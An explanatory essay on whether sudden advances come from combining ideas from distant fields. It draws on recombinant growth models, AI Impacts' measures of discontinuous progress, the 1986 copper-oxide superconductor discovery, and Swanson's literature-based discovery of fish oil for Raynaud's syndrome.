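# Sudden advances in machine learning from combining the ideas of distant fields

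## The claim and how to test it

Recombination means making something new by joining existing ideas, methods or materials, and economists have long treated it as the ordinary source of invention. Joseph Schumpeter wrote of entrepreneurs who carry out "new combinations" of the means of production. Nelson (1959) defined an invention as a new combination of elements, which may themselves be new or old, and remarked that often few of them are new, as in a modern textile machine, where every piece is familiar.

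Thomas Edison combined two closely related ideas, his light bulb and the established gas distribution network, to conceive of a home electric lighting network. A more distant combination began when the first images from the Hubble Space Telescope came back blurred. Scientists sharpened them with existing deconvolution algorithms, which estimate what a picture looked like before the blur, and doctors later adopted the same algorithms for early screening. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes both cases and defines the distance between two ideas as their conceptual dissimilarity. A rougher test is enough for whole fields, which are distant if their researchers seldom read or cite one another.

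Cases like Hubble's have encouraged a larger claim about where sudden advances come from. It has four steps:

1. Advances come from recombination.
2. Researchers in different fields read so little of one another's work that many good combinations go untried.
3. The untried combinations accumulate.
4. Whoever learns to find them will get many advances at once.

A *knowledge overhang*, if one exists, is an accumulated stock of published results that no one has yet combined but that would yield an advance if someone did.

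If the combination can include new elements, as Nelson allows, it is nearly true by definition that advances come from recombination. The claim should therefore be that they come mostly from combining existing elements. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) used a language model to search the abstracts of AI papers from 2019 to 2024 and collected 28,164 explicitly described recombinations. About a quarter crossed disciplines. The share was 54.1% when an idea from one area had inspired a solution in another, as when the flocking of birds suggests a way to coordinate drones, but only 9.6% when researchers had blended several concepts into one approach. So AI research routinely borrows from distant fields, at least for inspiration. The figures don't show how many good borrowings were missed, or whether the ones collected were any good.

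This first step is still open to doubt. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas*, an analysis of 49 million scholarly works, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) point out that breakthroughs have not kept pace with the explosive growth in scientists and publications, even though that growth should have multiplied the chances to combine ideas. Ideas also compete, and an advance may matter because it replaces an older idea. Teng, an economist who works on the same question, calls the empirical evidence on combinatorial growth thin.

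The separation of fields has firmer support. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) models a researcher as able to reach A^φ ideas out of a world stock of A, where φ is between 0 and 1. The share within reach is then A^(φ−1), which shrinks as A grows. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%. When the stock grows to 1,000,000, the researcher can reach 1,000, but that is only 0.1%. The value of φ reflects what people can look up as well as what they remember, so a better search engine raises it.

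But growing fields also split into subspecialties with their own literatures. Malliaraki argues that this multiplies what the information scientist Don Swanson called "undiscovered public knowledge", the connections that nobody has drawn between published findings. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) puts the number of published papers at around 100 million.

### Counting the combinations

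*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) describes mathematically how ideas accumulate. In the model, new ideas come from pairing old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties, and each successful pairing adds an idea that can be used in later pairings. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the stock from 1,000 to 2,000 ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

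Suppose researchers can examine 500,000 pairs of ideas a year. With 1,000 ideas, they can examine every pair within the year. Another 1,000 ideas add 1,499,500 pairs, which take three years. Doubling the number of researchers along with the ideas cuts this to a year and a half, but if both double again, the new pairs take the larger workforce three years. Weitzman's main conclusion is that progress is eventually limited by the capacity to examine pairs rather than by the supply of ideas.

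Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* follows such a process through time. It starts with 100 ideas, which give 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs produce a new idea. The number of ideas grows to 149, then to 210, and after a few more rounds it grows explosively. By the sixth round there are 153 million pairs to test. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year, so from then on growth depends on the resources available for testing. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a related model to explain the Industrial Revolution as a takeoff that was bound to follow a very long period of slow change. Their account doesn't require anyone to have become better at searching, so it is a rival explanation for at least some sudden progress.

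Weitzman's count shows that the number of untried pairs keeps growing, but not that distant pairs are better than near ones, or that many of the untried pairs are useful. Clancy's 1% is only an illustration, and another of Clancy's examples, based on a model by the economist Charles Jones, is less encouraging. It assumes that the productivity of combinations follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the best existing method has a productivity of 0, one new combination in two will beat it. At 1, about one in six will. At 5, researchers must try more than 3 million combinations on average to find an improvement. A huge backlog of untried pairs could therefore contain very few improvements on a mature method.

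How quickly these advances can be found also depends on what it takes to examine a pair of ideas. If reading is enough to rule out most pairs, a better reader can find the advances quickly, but if every pair needs an experiment, lab work will still limit the pace, as it did for Edison, who tried thousands of materials before one worked as a filament. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a search that relies on reading, in which a language model would continually sample pairs of concepts and look for links between them, and a second model would filter the results. This would be expensive because most pairs are useless. Even if searching becomes cheaper, researchers may not look in distant fields. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied narrowed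 by 4.63%.

### Knowledge overhang and hardware overhang

An older term in writing on AI, *hardware overhang*, sounds similar. It means existing computing power that would give a jump in performance once someone finds a suitable method. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, describes nearly the same thing, a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies the term more narrowly, to a world that has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software arrives.

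In a hardware overhang, computers are already powerful enough to run a method that nobody has developed. In a knowledge overhang, the parts of a method have been published, but nobody has combined them. Combining them can also end a hardware overhang, if the resulting method suits existing computers. An old method that nobody could use until faster computers arrived is not a case of knowledge overhang.

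Large stocks of hardware do not by themselves produce a jump either. Searching for a design probably takes far more computation than training a system, and training takes more than running it, so whoever finds a good design may be able to run a great many copies immediately. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds this a weak argument for a jump, because the copies would usually replace software that was only slightly worse.

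### Why a combination comes late

Two ideas sometimes sit in print for thirty years before anyone combines them because nobody looked. Elicit mentions papers in poorly indexed journals and in languages that few researchers read, and Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) describes papers that attract little attention for years and then gather many citations. But some papers are obscure because they are bad, so a long delay alone doesn't show that nobody looked.

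An invention may also come late because something other than the idea was missing. Eden (2023), in *What obvious thing are we missing?*, believes that people could have made many inventions sooner by combining what they had, but concedes that the bicycle needed affordable light metal and rubber. Without those materials, a clever reader in an earlier century could have drawn a bicycle but not built one worth riding.

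Another possible explanation is that somebody tried the combination and it failed. This is the hardest explanation to rule out, because researchers seldom publish their failures, and several people may have tried and failed to combine a pair that looks untouched in the literature. It can also overlap with the previous explanation, if the first attempt failed because a part was missing and a later one succeeded when that part became available.

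Dates help show whether a missing part or neglect delayed a combination. If the combination came within a year or two of the last necessary part, researchers had probably been waiting for that part. If every part had been available for decades and there is no trace of an attempt, neglect is the more likely explanation. A better reader of the literature can find only the combinations that were neglected.

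### Measuring a jump

Whether an advance was sudden depends on the rate of progress before it. A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured quantity, with its size expressed in years of progress at that earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size by choosing a trend for the earlier data, working out how many years that trend would have taken to produce the new progress, and subtracting the years that actually passed.

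Suppose a quantity rises from 10 to 20 in ten years and reaches 45 in year eleven. If the trend was a straight line, the quantity had been gaining 1 a year, so the gain of 25 would have taken 25 years. It took one, so the discontinuity is 24 years. If the trend was exponential, the quantity had been doubling every ten years, so multiplying by 2.25 would have taken 10 × log₂(2.25), or about 11.7 years. Subtracting the year that passed gives a discontinuity of about 11 years.

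The same data give a jump of 11 years on the exponential curve and 24 on the other, and two data points are too few to show which curve is right. AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases, and reserves the word "robust" for jumps that a researcher judged to be clear departures from an established trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of 38 historical trends, classes a discontinuity as substantial if it is at least ten years and as large if it is at least a hundred. The example counts as substantial on either curve, though only just on the exponential one.

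The method leaves out two kinds of change that people might well call sudden. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. The first of anything also has no earlier rate to compare it with. For example, the first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which on this measure is infinitely many years of progress. This second gap matters here because combining distant ideas sometimes creates an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

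Machine learning at least offers plenty of measurements. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers repeatedly run examples through it, calculate how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They then score the model on examples kept out of training. Sternlicht and Hope, for instance, had 580 abstracts labelled by hand, trained their model on 364 and tested it on the other 216. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.76 at telling whether an abstract described a recombination, which was about the level of agreement among the human annotators. It scored only 0.45 at identifying which ideas were combined, where the annotators' agreement was about 0.65.

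A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. A higher benchmark score may come from a new idea or from more compute, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Four questions for each case

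1. **How distant were the fields?** Citations between them give one measure, and the similarity of their texts gives another. Bazzichi and colleagues build into their model the assumption that distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger gains when they do. Famous successes cannot test the first half of that, since the failures are missing from the record.
2. **How long did the parts lie unused, and why?** The clock starts when the last necessary part became available, which may be long after the first.
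3. **How large was the jump, and how fast?** Size is the discontinuity in years. Speed is the calendar time between joining the ideas and having a working result, and an idea that needs a decade of trials is slow however good it looks on the day.
4. **Did the gain last?** In the worked example, if the quantity stays at 45 for 24 years after the jump, the old straight line catches up and the world is where it would have been anyway. A jump can also begin a faster trend. According to AI Impacts, the output of books in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and shortly after the invention of the printing press the doubling time fell to 43.

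## High-temperature superconductors and how often such jumps occur

Below its critical temperature, a superconductor carries electricity with no resistance. Physicists found the first one, mercury, in 1911. It superconducts only below 4.2 K, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Over the following decades they tested mostly metals and alloys, and the highest known critical temperature rose slowly to 23.3 K in 1973, then stalled. Many physicists thought it could not go much higher, because they took the standard theory of superconductivity, called BCS theory after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, to set a limit near 30 K.

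In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, passed that limit with a ceramic made of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. French chemists had already published work on very similar materials, which they were interested in as catalysts.

### Oxide specialists looking for superconductors

In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) trace the discovery to their laboratory's long experience with perovskites, a family of oxides that share a crystal structure and are mostly insulators. Müller had studied them for years, and Bednorz, a crystallographer, knew how to grow them and change their composition. Müller had also worked on superconductivity during a sabbatical that began in 1978, and Bednorz had supplied a colleague with crystals of strontium titanate, an oxide that superconducts at 0.3 K. Adding niobium raised this temperature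 to at most 1.2 K.

Other researchers had already taken oxides seriously. They had found two that superconduct at about 13 K, one in 1973 and one in 1975, and the second led to more work in the United States and Japan. Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, writes that one can date superconductivity in the oxides to 1964 if any temperature counts, to 1986 if it must occur above 20 K, or to 1987 if it must occur above 77 K.

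Most of the field was looking elsewhere. According to Bussmann-Holder and Müller (2010), in *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition metal oxides*, the search had long followed the advice of the physicist Bernd Matthias, who favoured simple metallic compounds and ruled out oxides. Matthias may have changed his mind before he died in 1980. The physicist Paul Chu told Riordon, in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, that in their last conversations the two had agreed that the future lay in perovskite-like oxides. But Bednorz recalls in CERN's *An interview with Dr. Georg Bednorz* that he and Müller told nobody about their approach because they expected specialists to find it absurd. Bednorz made the samples during the day and measured them in the evening on another group's equipment.

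Their reasoning started from BCS theory itself. In that theory, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs move without resistance. The critical temperature T follows from

kT = 1.13 ħω × exp(−1/NV),

where k converts temperature into energy, ħω is the typical energy of the vibrations, N measures how many electron states are available, and V is the strength of the binding. Because NV sits inside an exponential, small changes matter a lot: raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the critical temperature by about five. Oxides have a low N, but their V can be high.

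Bednorz and Müller looked for an oxide with a very high V by considering ions that distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them (the Jahn-Teller effect). An electron that drags such a distortion through the crystal interacts strongly with the crystal's vibrations. Certain ions of nickel, iron and copper distort their surroundings in this way.

Bednorz and Müller began in 1983 with lanthanum nickel oxide. Replacing some of the nickel with aluminium, or some of the lanthanum with yttrium, made it conduct worse. By 1985 they were wondering whether the material they were looking for existed. They tried adding copper and cooled the samples to 4 K, but again found no superconductivity. Bednorz then took a break from the laboratory to read the literature.

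### A compound made for catalysis

In late 1985 Bednorz came across "The oxygen defect perovskite Ba La4 Cu5 O13.4, a metallic conductor" (Crystallography Open Database, *Information card for entry 1001854*), an article on a barium lanthanum copper oxide by Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau, chemists in Caen. The compound was an oxide, conducted electricity, and contained copper ions with two different charges, which was everything Bednorz and Müller were looking for.

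The Caen group had measured the compound's conductivity from 300 °C down to −100 °C (173 K). Chu remembers a lower temperature, and told Garisto (2023) that the group had cooled it to 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen. Both temperatures are far too high to reveal the kind of superconductor that Bednorz and Müller later found. The French chemists were interested in how such oxides catalyse reactions at high temperatures, so they had little reason to pay for liquid helium and go colder.

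Other chemists had also handled such materials. Bednorz and Müller mention that a Bordeaux group worked on layered copper oxides in 1973, as did Shaplygin and colleagues in 1979, both with an interest in catalysis. Crystallography Open Database's *Structure 1001204* records that the Caen laboratory published on lanthanum strontium copper oxides in 1981. These have the layered structure that later proved important. The composition in that record has 1.2 strontium atoms for each copper atom, whereas the strontium sample that Bednorz and Müller later reported as superconducting near 40 K had 0.2, so even a physicist who had read the 1981 paper and cooled that compound might not have found superconductivity.

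Bednorz made a first batch within a day of reading the article. A visit from IBM's director of research and a long holiday delayed the measurement until mid-January 1986, when the resistance of a sample suddenly dropped by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, Bednorz and Müller had changed the recipe so that the drop began at 35 K.

Bednorz and Müller tried to copy a compound from the French article, but their method, which started from a solution, produced a mixture of compounds. The one they had tried to copy turned out not to superconduct, while a layered compound in the same sample did. They call this a stroke of luck. Someone who had followed the French recipe exactly would have missed the discovery, even after testing the result at every temperature down to absolute zero.

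Because false alarms were common in the field, Bednorz and Müller (1986) gave their paper a cautious title, *Possible high Tc superconductivity in the Ba−La−Cu−O system*. They reported only that the material lost its electrical resistance. Once a new instrument was ready in September, they showed that it also expels magnetic fields, the other mark of a superconductor. According to Garisto, nobody cited the paper in 1986, but more than a thousand papers cited it in 1987.

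That changed when a group in Tokyo and Chu's group in Houston confirmed the result late in 1986. Chu found that pressure raised the critical temperature to almost 50 K, which suggested replacing lanthanum with smaller ions. In late January 1987, Maw-Kuen Wu, Jim Ashburn and T. J. Torng, Chu's collaborators at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, tried yttrium. The new compound, yttrium barium copper oxide, superconducted at 93 K. Their equipment was poorly suited to measuring superconductivity at such a high temperature. Chu told Riordon that low-temperature laboratories at the time seldom calibrated their thermometers above 25 K.

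### How large the jump was

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* models the record temperature as rising linearly until 1986 and estimates that the jump to 35 K equaled 26 years of progress. The further 58 K jump to 93 K equaled 140 years of progress, since the record had risen by an average of only 0.41 K a year since 1911.

The step that brought two fields together raised the record by as much as 26 years of progress at the previous rate, and the follow-up raised it by as much as 140. By the time Wu's group tried yttrium, copper oxides were the most exciting materials in superconductivity, and swapping one ion for a similar one was an ordinary next step. The first step made the second possible, but a count of large jumps in the record would include only the second.

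The record temperature for superconductivity had passed 130 K by 1993, while on the old trend it would be only about 51 K even now. Progress then slowed. Holm, who writes on physics and energy, reports that the record at ordinary pressure stayed at 133 K from 1993 until March 2026, when Chu and Liangzi Deng published a result of 151 K. That is a rise of 18 K in 33 years, or 0.55 K a year, close to the pace before 1986.

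A higher critical temperature also did less for technology than people expected. Garisto writes that the new compounds proved unsuitable for commercial and industrial use. Bednorz is more positive, pointing out that they carry current to more than 1,200 magnets at the particle physics laboratory CERN and that a cable on Long Island has been in the power grid since 2007. But Bednorz says most of the applications people imagined have not got past the prototype stage.

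### Recombination, measurement and luck

Bednorz and Müller chose their material by combining knowledge from three fields. They used a theory from superconductivity research to choose among oxides they knew from other work, and they found the decisive compound in an article on a third subject. The fields were fairly distant, though both men had worked in two of them.

The theory may have led Bednorz and Müller to copper for reasons that were partly wrong. If crystal vibrations alone bind the electrons, replacing the oxygen with a heavier isotope should lower the critical temperature by a predictable amount. Researchers at AT&T found no change in the yttrium compound, and a more accurate experiment showed only a small one. Bednorz and Müller concluded in their lecture that more than one interaction was probably at work.

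The parts lay unused for roughly five to 13 years, five counting from the Caen work on strontium compounds and 13 from the layered oxides made in Bordeaux. Bednorz found the Caen article in the year it came out, so better reading could have saved only months there. The theoretical ideas that guided the choice of ions date from 1979 to 1983, but a physicist could have cooled a sample and measured its resistance without them, so the cause of the delay looks more like neglect than a missing part. The neglected step was a measurement, however. Reading could have shown that these oxides were worth testing, but not that they superconduct.

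Magnesium diboride is an even simpler case because it was already a known compound when physicists discovered in 2001 that it superconducts. Bednorz remembers the discovery as coming "out of the blue". Magnesium diboride has a lower critical temperature than the copper oxides, but it seemed easier to make into wires. Riordon mentions a packed session on it at the American Physical Society's meeting that March. It may have been useful, but it set no record, so it adds nothing to the trend that AI Impacts measured.

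Both discoveries fit Weitzman's point that the capacity to examine possibilities can limit progress more than the supply of ideas. Chemists knew of far more compounds than anyone had cooled to a few kelvin. A careful reader of the literature could have shortened the list, but somebody still had to test the compounds and would have needed some luck with the recipe for making them.

### The AI Impacts survey

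One famous discovery doesn't show how common such jumps are. For its survey of technological trends, AI Impacts collected possible examples from its staff's knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, for which it offered bounties. It then looked for measurements relevant to each example, preferring those with good historical data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

They found 63 events that advanced at least one trend by ten years or more. Grace (2020), a researcher at AI Impacts, counts ten as large and robust, meaning clear jumps of more than a century. Another five were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years, and the remaining 48 were departures from trends too noisy, short or sparse for the jump to stand out. The yttrium compound is one of the ten, but the 1986 compound is in neither group of clear jumps.

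The table gives the size of each of the ten jumps and the causes Grace suggests. The last column is a judgement about whether the advance depended on combining distant fields.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Main causes | Joined distant fields? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Building on a new scale | No |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition | No |
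| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Telegraphy extended under the sea | In part |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Persistence and new money | No |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | An unusual military aim | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes reached the necessary range | No |
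| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Demand and a new design theory | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range | No |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials | Through the 1986 compound |

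Several of these jumps came mostly from building something bigger. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a shell 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. The second Atlantic cable owed much to Cyrus West Field, who kept raising money and forming companies after earlier cables failed.

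The jumps in speed from the first Atlantic flight and the first missile had a different, almost arithmetical cause. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour. Had it been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest liners. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as ships, so 16 years of steady improvement appeared in the record all at once. A missile has to cross most of the distance without power, which takes a speed of roughly 7,000 knots even on the shortest route, so the first one to get across was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

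That leaves the first telegraph, nuclear weapons and the superconductor. The telegraph already worked on land, and engineers had to combine it with long undersea cables. This was a combination of sorts, but within telegraphy, and it gained so many years of progress only because the alternative was a ship. The first cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, and a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

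Nuclear weapons combined two distant fields, atomic physics and the making of explosives. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. But nuclear fission was a recent discovery, not one found in old, neglected literature, and the Manhattan Project spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars to exploit it. Among the ten cases, only the superconductor drew on such literature, and it did so in the smaller jump of the year before.

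### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. These jumps occurred about once every thousand years per trend and accounted for 14% of the progress in the trends, on average. AI Impacts warns that these figures are a loose upper bound, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump.

The choice of measurement matters just as much. Sixteen of the trends tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, that is desirable but is not the product's main purpose. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A rich patron can order a bigger ship but not a general improvement in transport. The assumed curve can matter too. The sizes of British warships roughly followed a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was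 11 to 13 years ahead of its time rather than 400.

Famous inventions did not always cause discontinuities. Penicillin, for example, caused none in American deaths from syphilis. An earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias in *Added techprior database* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had jumps that looked big, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors. For aviation, Sempere credits the Wright brothers with being "more analytical and capable than any before them",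 which has more to do with careful testing than with combining ideas from distant fields.

Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives 4 in 50, or roughly a 10% chance that a technology will ever have a large, robust jump. Leaving out printing, the big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. From this, Sempere estimated a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at some point, and so about 0.1% a year for technologies in general.

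A member of the AI Impacts team replied that one-third might be too low. The team had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies, seven of which Sempere had marked as big jumps, and had found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. But the same researcher said the rate might also be too high, because some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies, and a broad enough category will contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle the rate, and found that the share of big jumps was 24% among both broad and narrow categories.

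Another critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival research someone can nearly always find a quantity that rose smoothly, even through the Industrial Revolution. The critic thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them, as they were for the Aztecs even though the growth of European ships may have been gradual. Sempere replied that the count did not depend on smooth charts. It included radar, which engineers had improved in several stages during the Second World War, because progress was fast overall and made German submarines much less effective. If anything, Sempere argued, too much searching for continuity would make 24% an underestimate.

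That answers the charge that Sempere explained jumps away, but the count still depends on one person's judgement of what was fast. The AI Impacts figures are based on data instead, but they cover only quantities that somebody happened to record. In both sets of results, large jumps happen in a minority of technologies.

Jumps from joining distant fields must be rarer still. If they make up one or two in ten of the large jumps, as in the table, and about 10% of technologies ever have a large jump, then only one or two technologies in a hundred would ever have one from joining distant fields. The 10% is a guess and the share comes from ten selected events, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. It also leaves out smaller jumps like the one in 1986, which was worth only 26 years of progress but led to one worth 140.

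## Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, the University of Chicago information scientist who coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge", proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome after bringing together two sets of medical articles that hardly ever referred to each other. He worked only with published articles, whereas Bednorz and Müller had to make and cool a material before they knew what they had found. His proposal began *literature-based discovery*, in which researchers form new hypotheses by linking published findings that nobody has linked before.

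In Raynaud's syndrome, cold temporarily stops the blood supply to the fingers, which turn pale and hurt. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes how Swanson linked the syndrome to fish oil. A few articles on the syndrome reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells did not change shape easily. Swanson then searched the literature on blood for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *Découverte de connaissances dans les bases de données bibliographiques* (Pierret, Dolfi and colleagues, 2005) describes two more links. These were the clumping of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, which fish oil reduces, and vascular reactivity, the readiness of blood vessels to tighten.

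One literature links fish oil (A) to changes in blood and vessels (B), and another links those changes to Raynaud's syndrome (C), so it is worth testing whether A affects C. These links don't prove that it does, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany the syndrome without causing it. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a 1996 review of their first ten years of work, Swanson and Smalheiser claim only that the method draws attention to associations that may deserve investigation.

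They look for two literatures that are complementary and noninteractive. Complementary literatures together yield something useful that neither contains alone. Noninteractive literatures do not cite each other, and other papers do not cite them together. If complementary literatures already interact, somebody has probably noticed the link.

Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Almost none of the articles in either group cited the other group, which made the link worth finding but also hard to find with the usual search aids. Shared sources and index terms would not have revealed it either, and Swanson had found it by trial and error.

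A gap in the literature does not prove that nobody had the idea, as Swanson and Smalheiser concede. Specialists had already come close, though their reasoning was different from Swanson's. In 1985, *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*, by Belch, Shaw and colleagues, reported a trial in 21 patients of a different oil, given as 12 capsules of fatty acids a day. The researchers wanted the body to make more prostaglandin E1, which doctors had already used against the syndrome but which is unstable.

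The findings Swanson combined were also fairly recent. Pierret and colleagues list example titles from both literatures, dated 1980 to 1984. Someone could have used the earliest of these articles to draw the link through platelets and clotting in 1981, about five years before Swanson did. Older articles might push that date back, but judging by these examples, the delay was similar to the one before the copper oxides.

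### The trial

The first test came from Albany Medical College. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, the placebo. The fish oil supplied 3.96 g of EPA and 2.64 g of DHA, two omega-3 fatty acids. After 12 weeks everyone took olive oil until week 17. The researchers measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, in air and in water as cold as 10 °C, and timed how long the flow took to stop.

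In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies illnesses such as scleroderma. Among the primary patients who had an attack in the laboratory at the start, five of 11 on fish oil could not be made to have one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

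The trial was small, and its result is less convincing than the reported p-value of 0.05 suggests. Five of 11 patients improved in the fish-oil group, compared with one of nine in the other group. If those six patients would have improved regardless of treatment, chance would put at least five of them in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time. The trial also measured attacks that researchers provoked in a laboratory, which may not match what patients notice in winter.

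*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) presented the trial as support for the method. The trial supports the hypothesis, but Swanson's proposal may not have prompted it. Joel Kremer, one of the Albany researchers, was already studying fish oil. Kremer, Jubiz and colleagues (1987) had given it to 40 volunteers with rheumatoid arthritis in a trial with two 14-week treatment periods and a four-week break. They published in April 1987, so they must have started by the summer of 1986, when Swanson's proposal was at most a few months old. The team already had fish oil, a rheumatology clinic and an interest in both, so it might well have tried Raynaud's next without Swanson's proposal.

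*The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials of complementary treatments for Raynaud's, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so fish oil may still help some patients, but 23 years after Swanson's proposal there was no good evidence that it did. *Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research* (Lardos, Aghaebrahimian and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless states that clinical work corroborated the hypothesis, which is a generous description of one small trial.

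### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's next case has better support. In 1988 he proposed that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, based on 65 articles about migraine and 63 about magnesium. *A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures* (Swanson, 1989) describes eleven connections between magnesium and migraine. One is that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that crosses the surface of the brain. Researchers thought this wave played a part in the early phase of a migraine attack. With a few exceptions, the two literatures did not cite each other.

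By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 groups of medical researchers had reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or a good response to supplements. *The promise of connected science*, a popular account, says that the idea surprised migraine researchers and that several therapeutic trials later confirmed it. This count of groups is weaker evidence than confirmation by trials, because it includes reports of deficiency, which don't show that supplements help.

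Moreau (2023) points out in *Literature-based discovery* that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine, and asks how much this personal motive, rather than the method, contributed to the discoveries. The motive may have made Swanson more persistent than another reader would have been, and it means the field's two best-known successes are not a random sample of what a search would find.

By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had described seven cases, but they mention later results in patients for only two, fish oil and magnesium. A third, on whether the amino acid arginine raises blood levels of a growth-related hormone, led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial. In two others, both about Alzheimer's disease, the literatures already cited each other, and the search added possible mechanisms. In one of these, the indirect links suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin, which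 seemed to protect against Alzheimer's, could also make patients' thinking worse.

### More links than anyone can test

To speed up the work, Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith. The user supplies the titles of articles on A and on C, and the program lists the words that occur in both, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. The user then discards irrelevant words and reads the remaining titles side by side. This is *closed discovery*, a search for links between two known concepts. In *open discovery*, only one concept, such as a disease, is known, and the aim is to find the other.

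Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, repeated the fish oil discovery by computer. They used the full records in Medline, the main database of biomedical articles, and counted how often each term occurred and how many records contained it. High counts pointed to related literatures worth exploring, and relative counts helped to isolate those that might contain a discovery. The link could therefore be found without repeating Swanson's trial and error, though Gordon and Lindsay knew what they were hoping to find.

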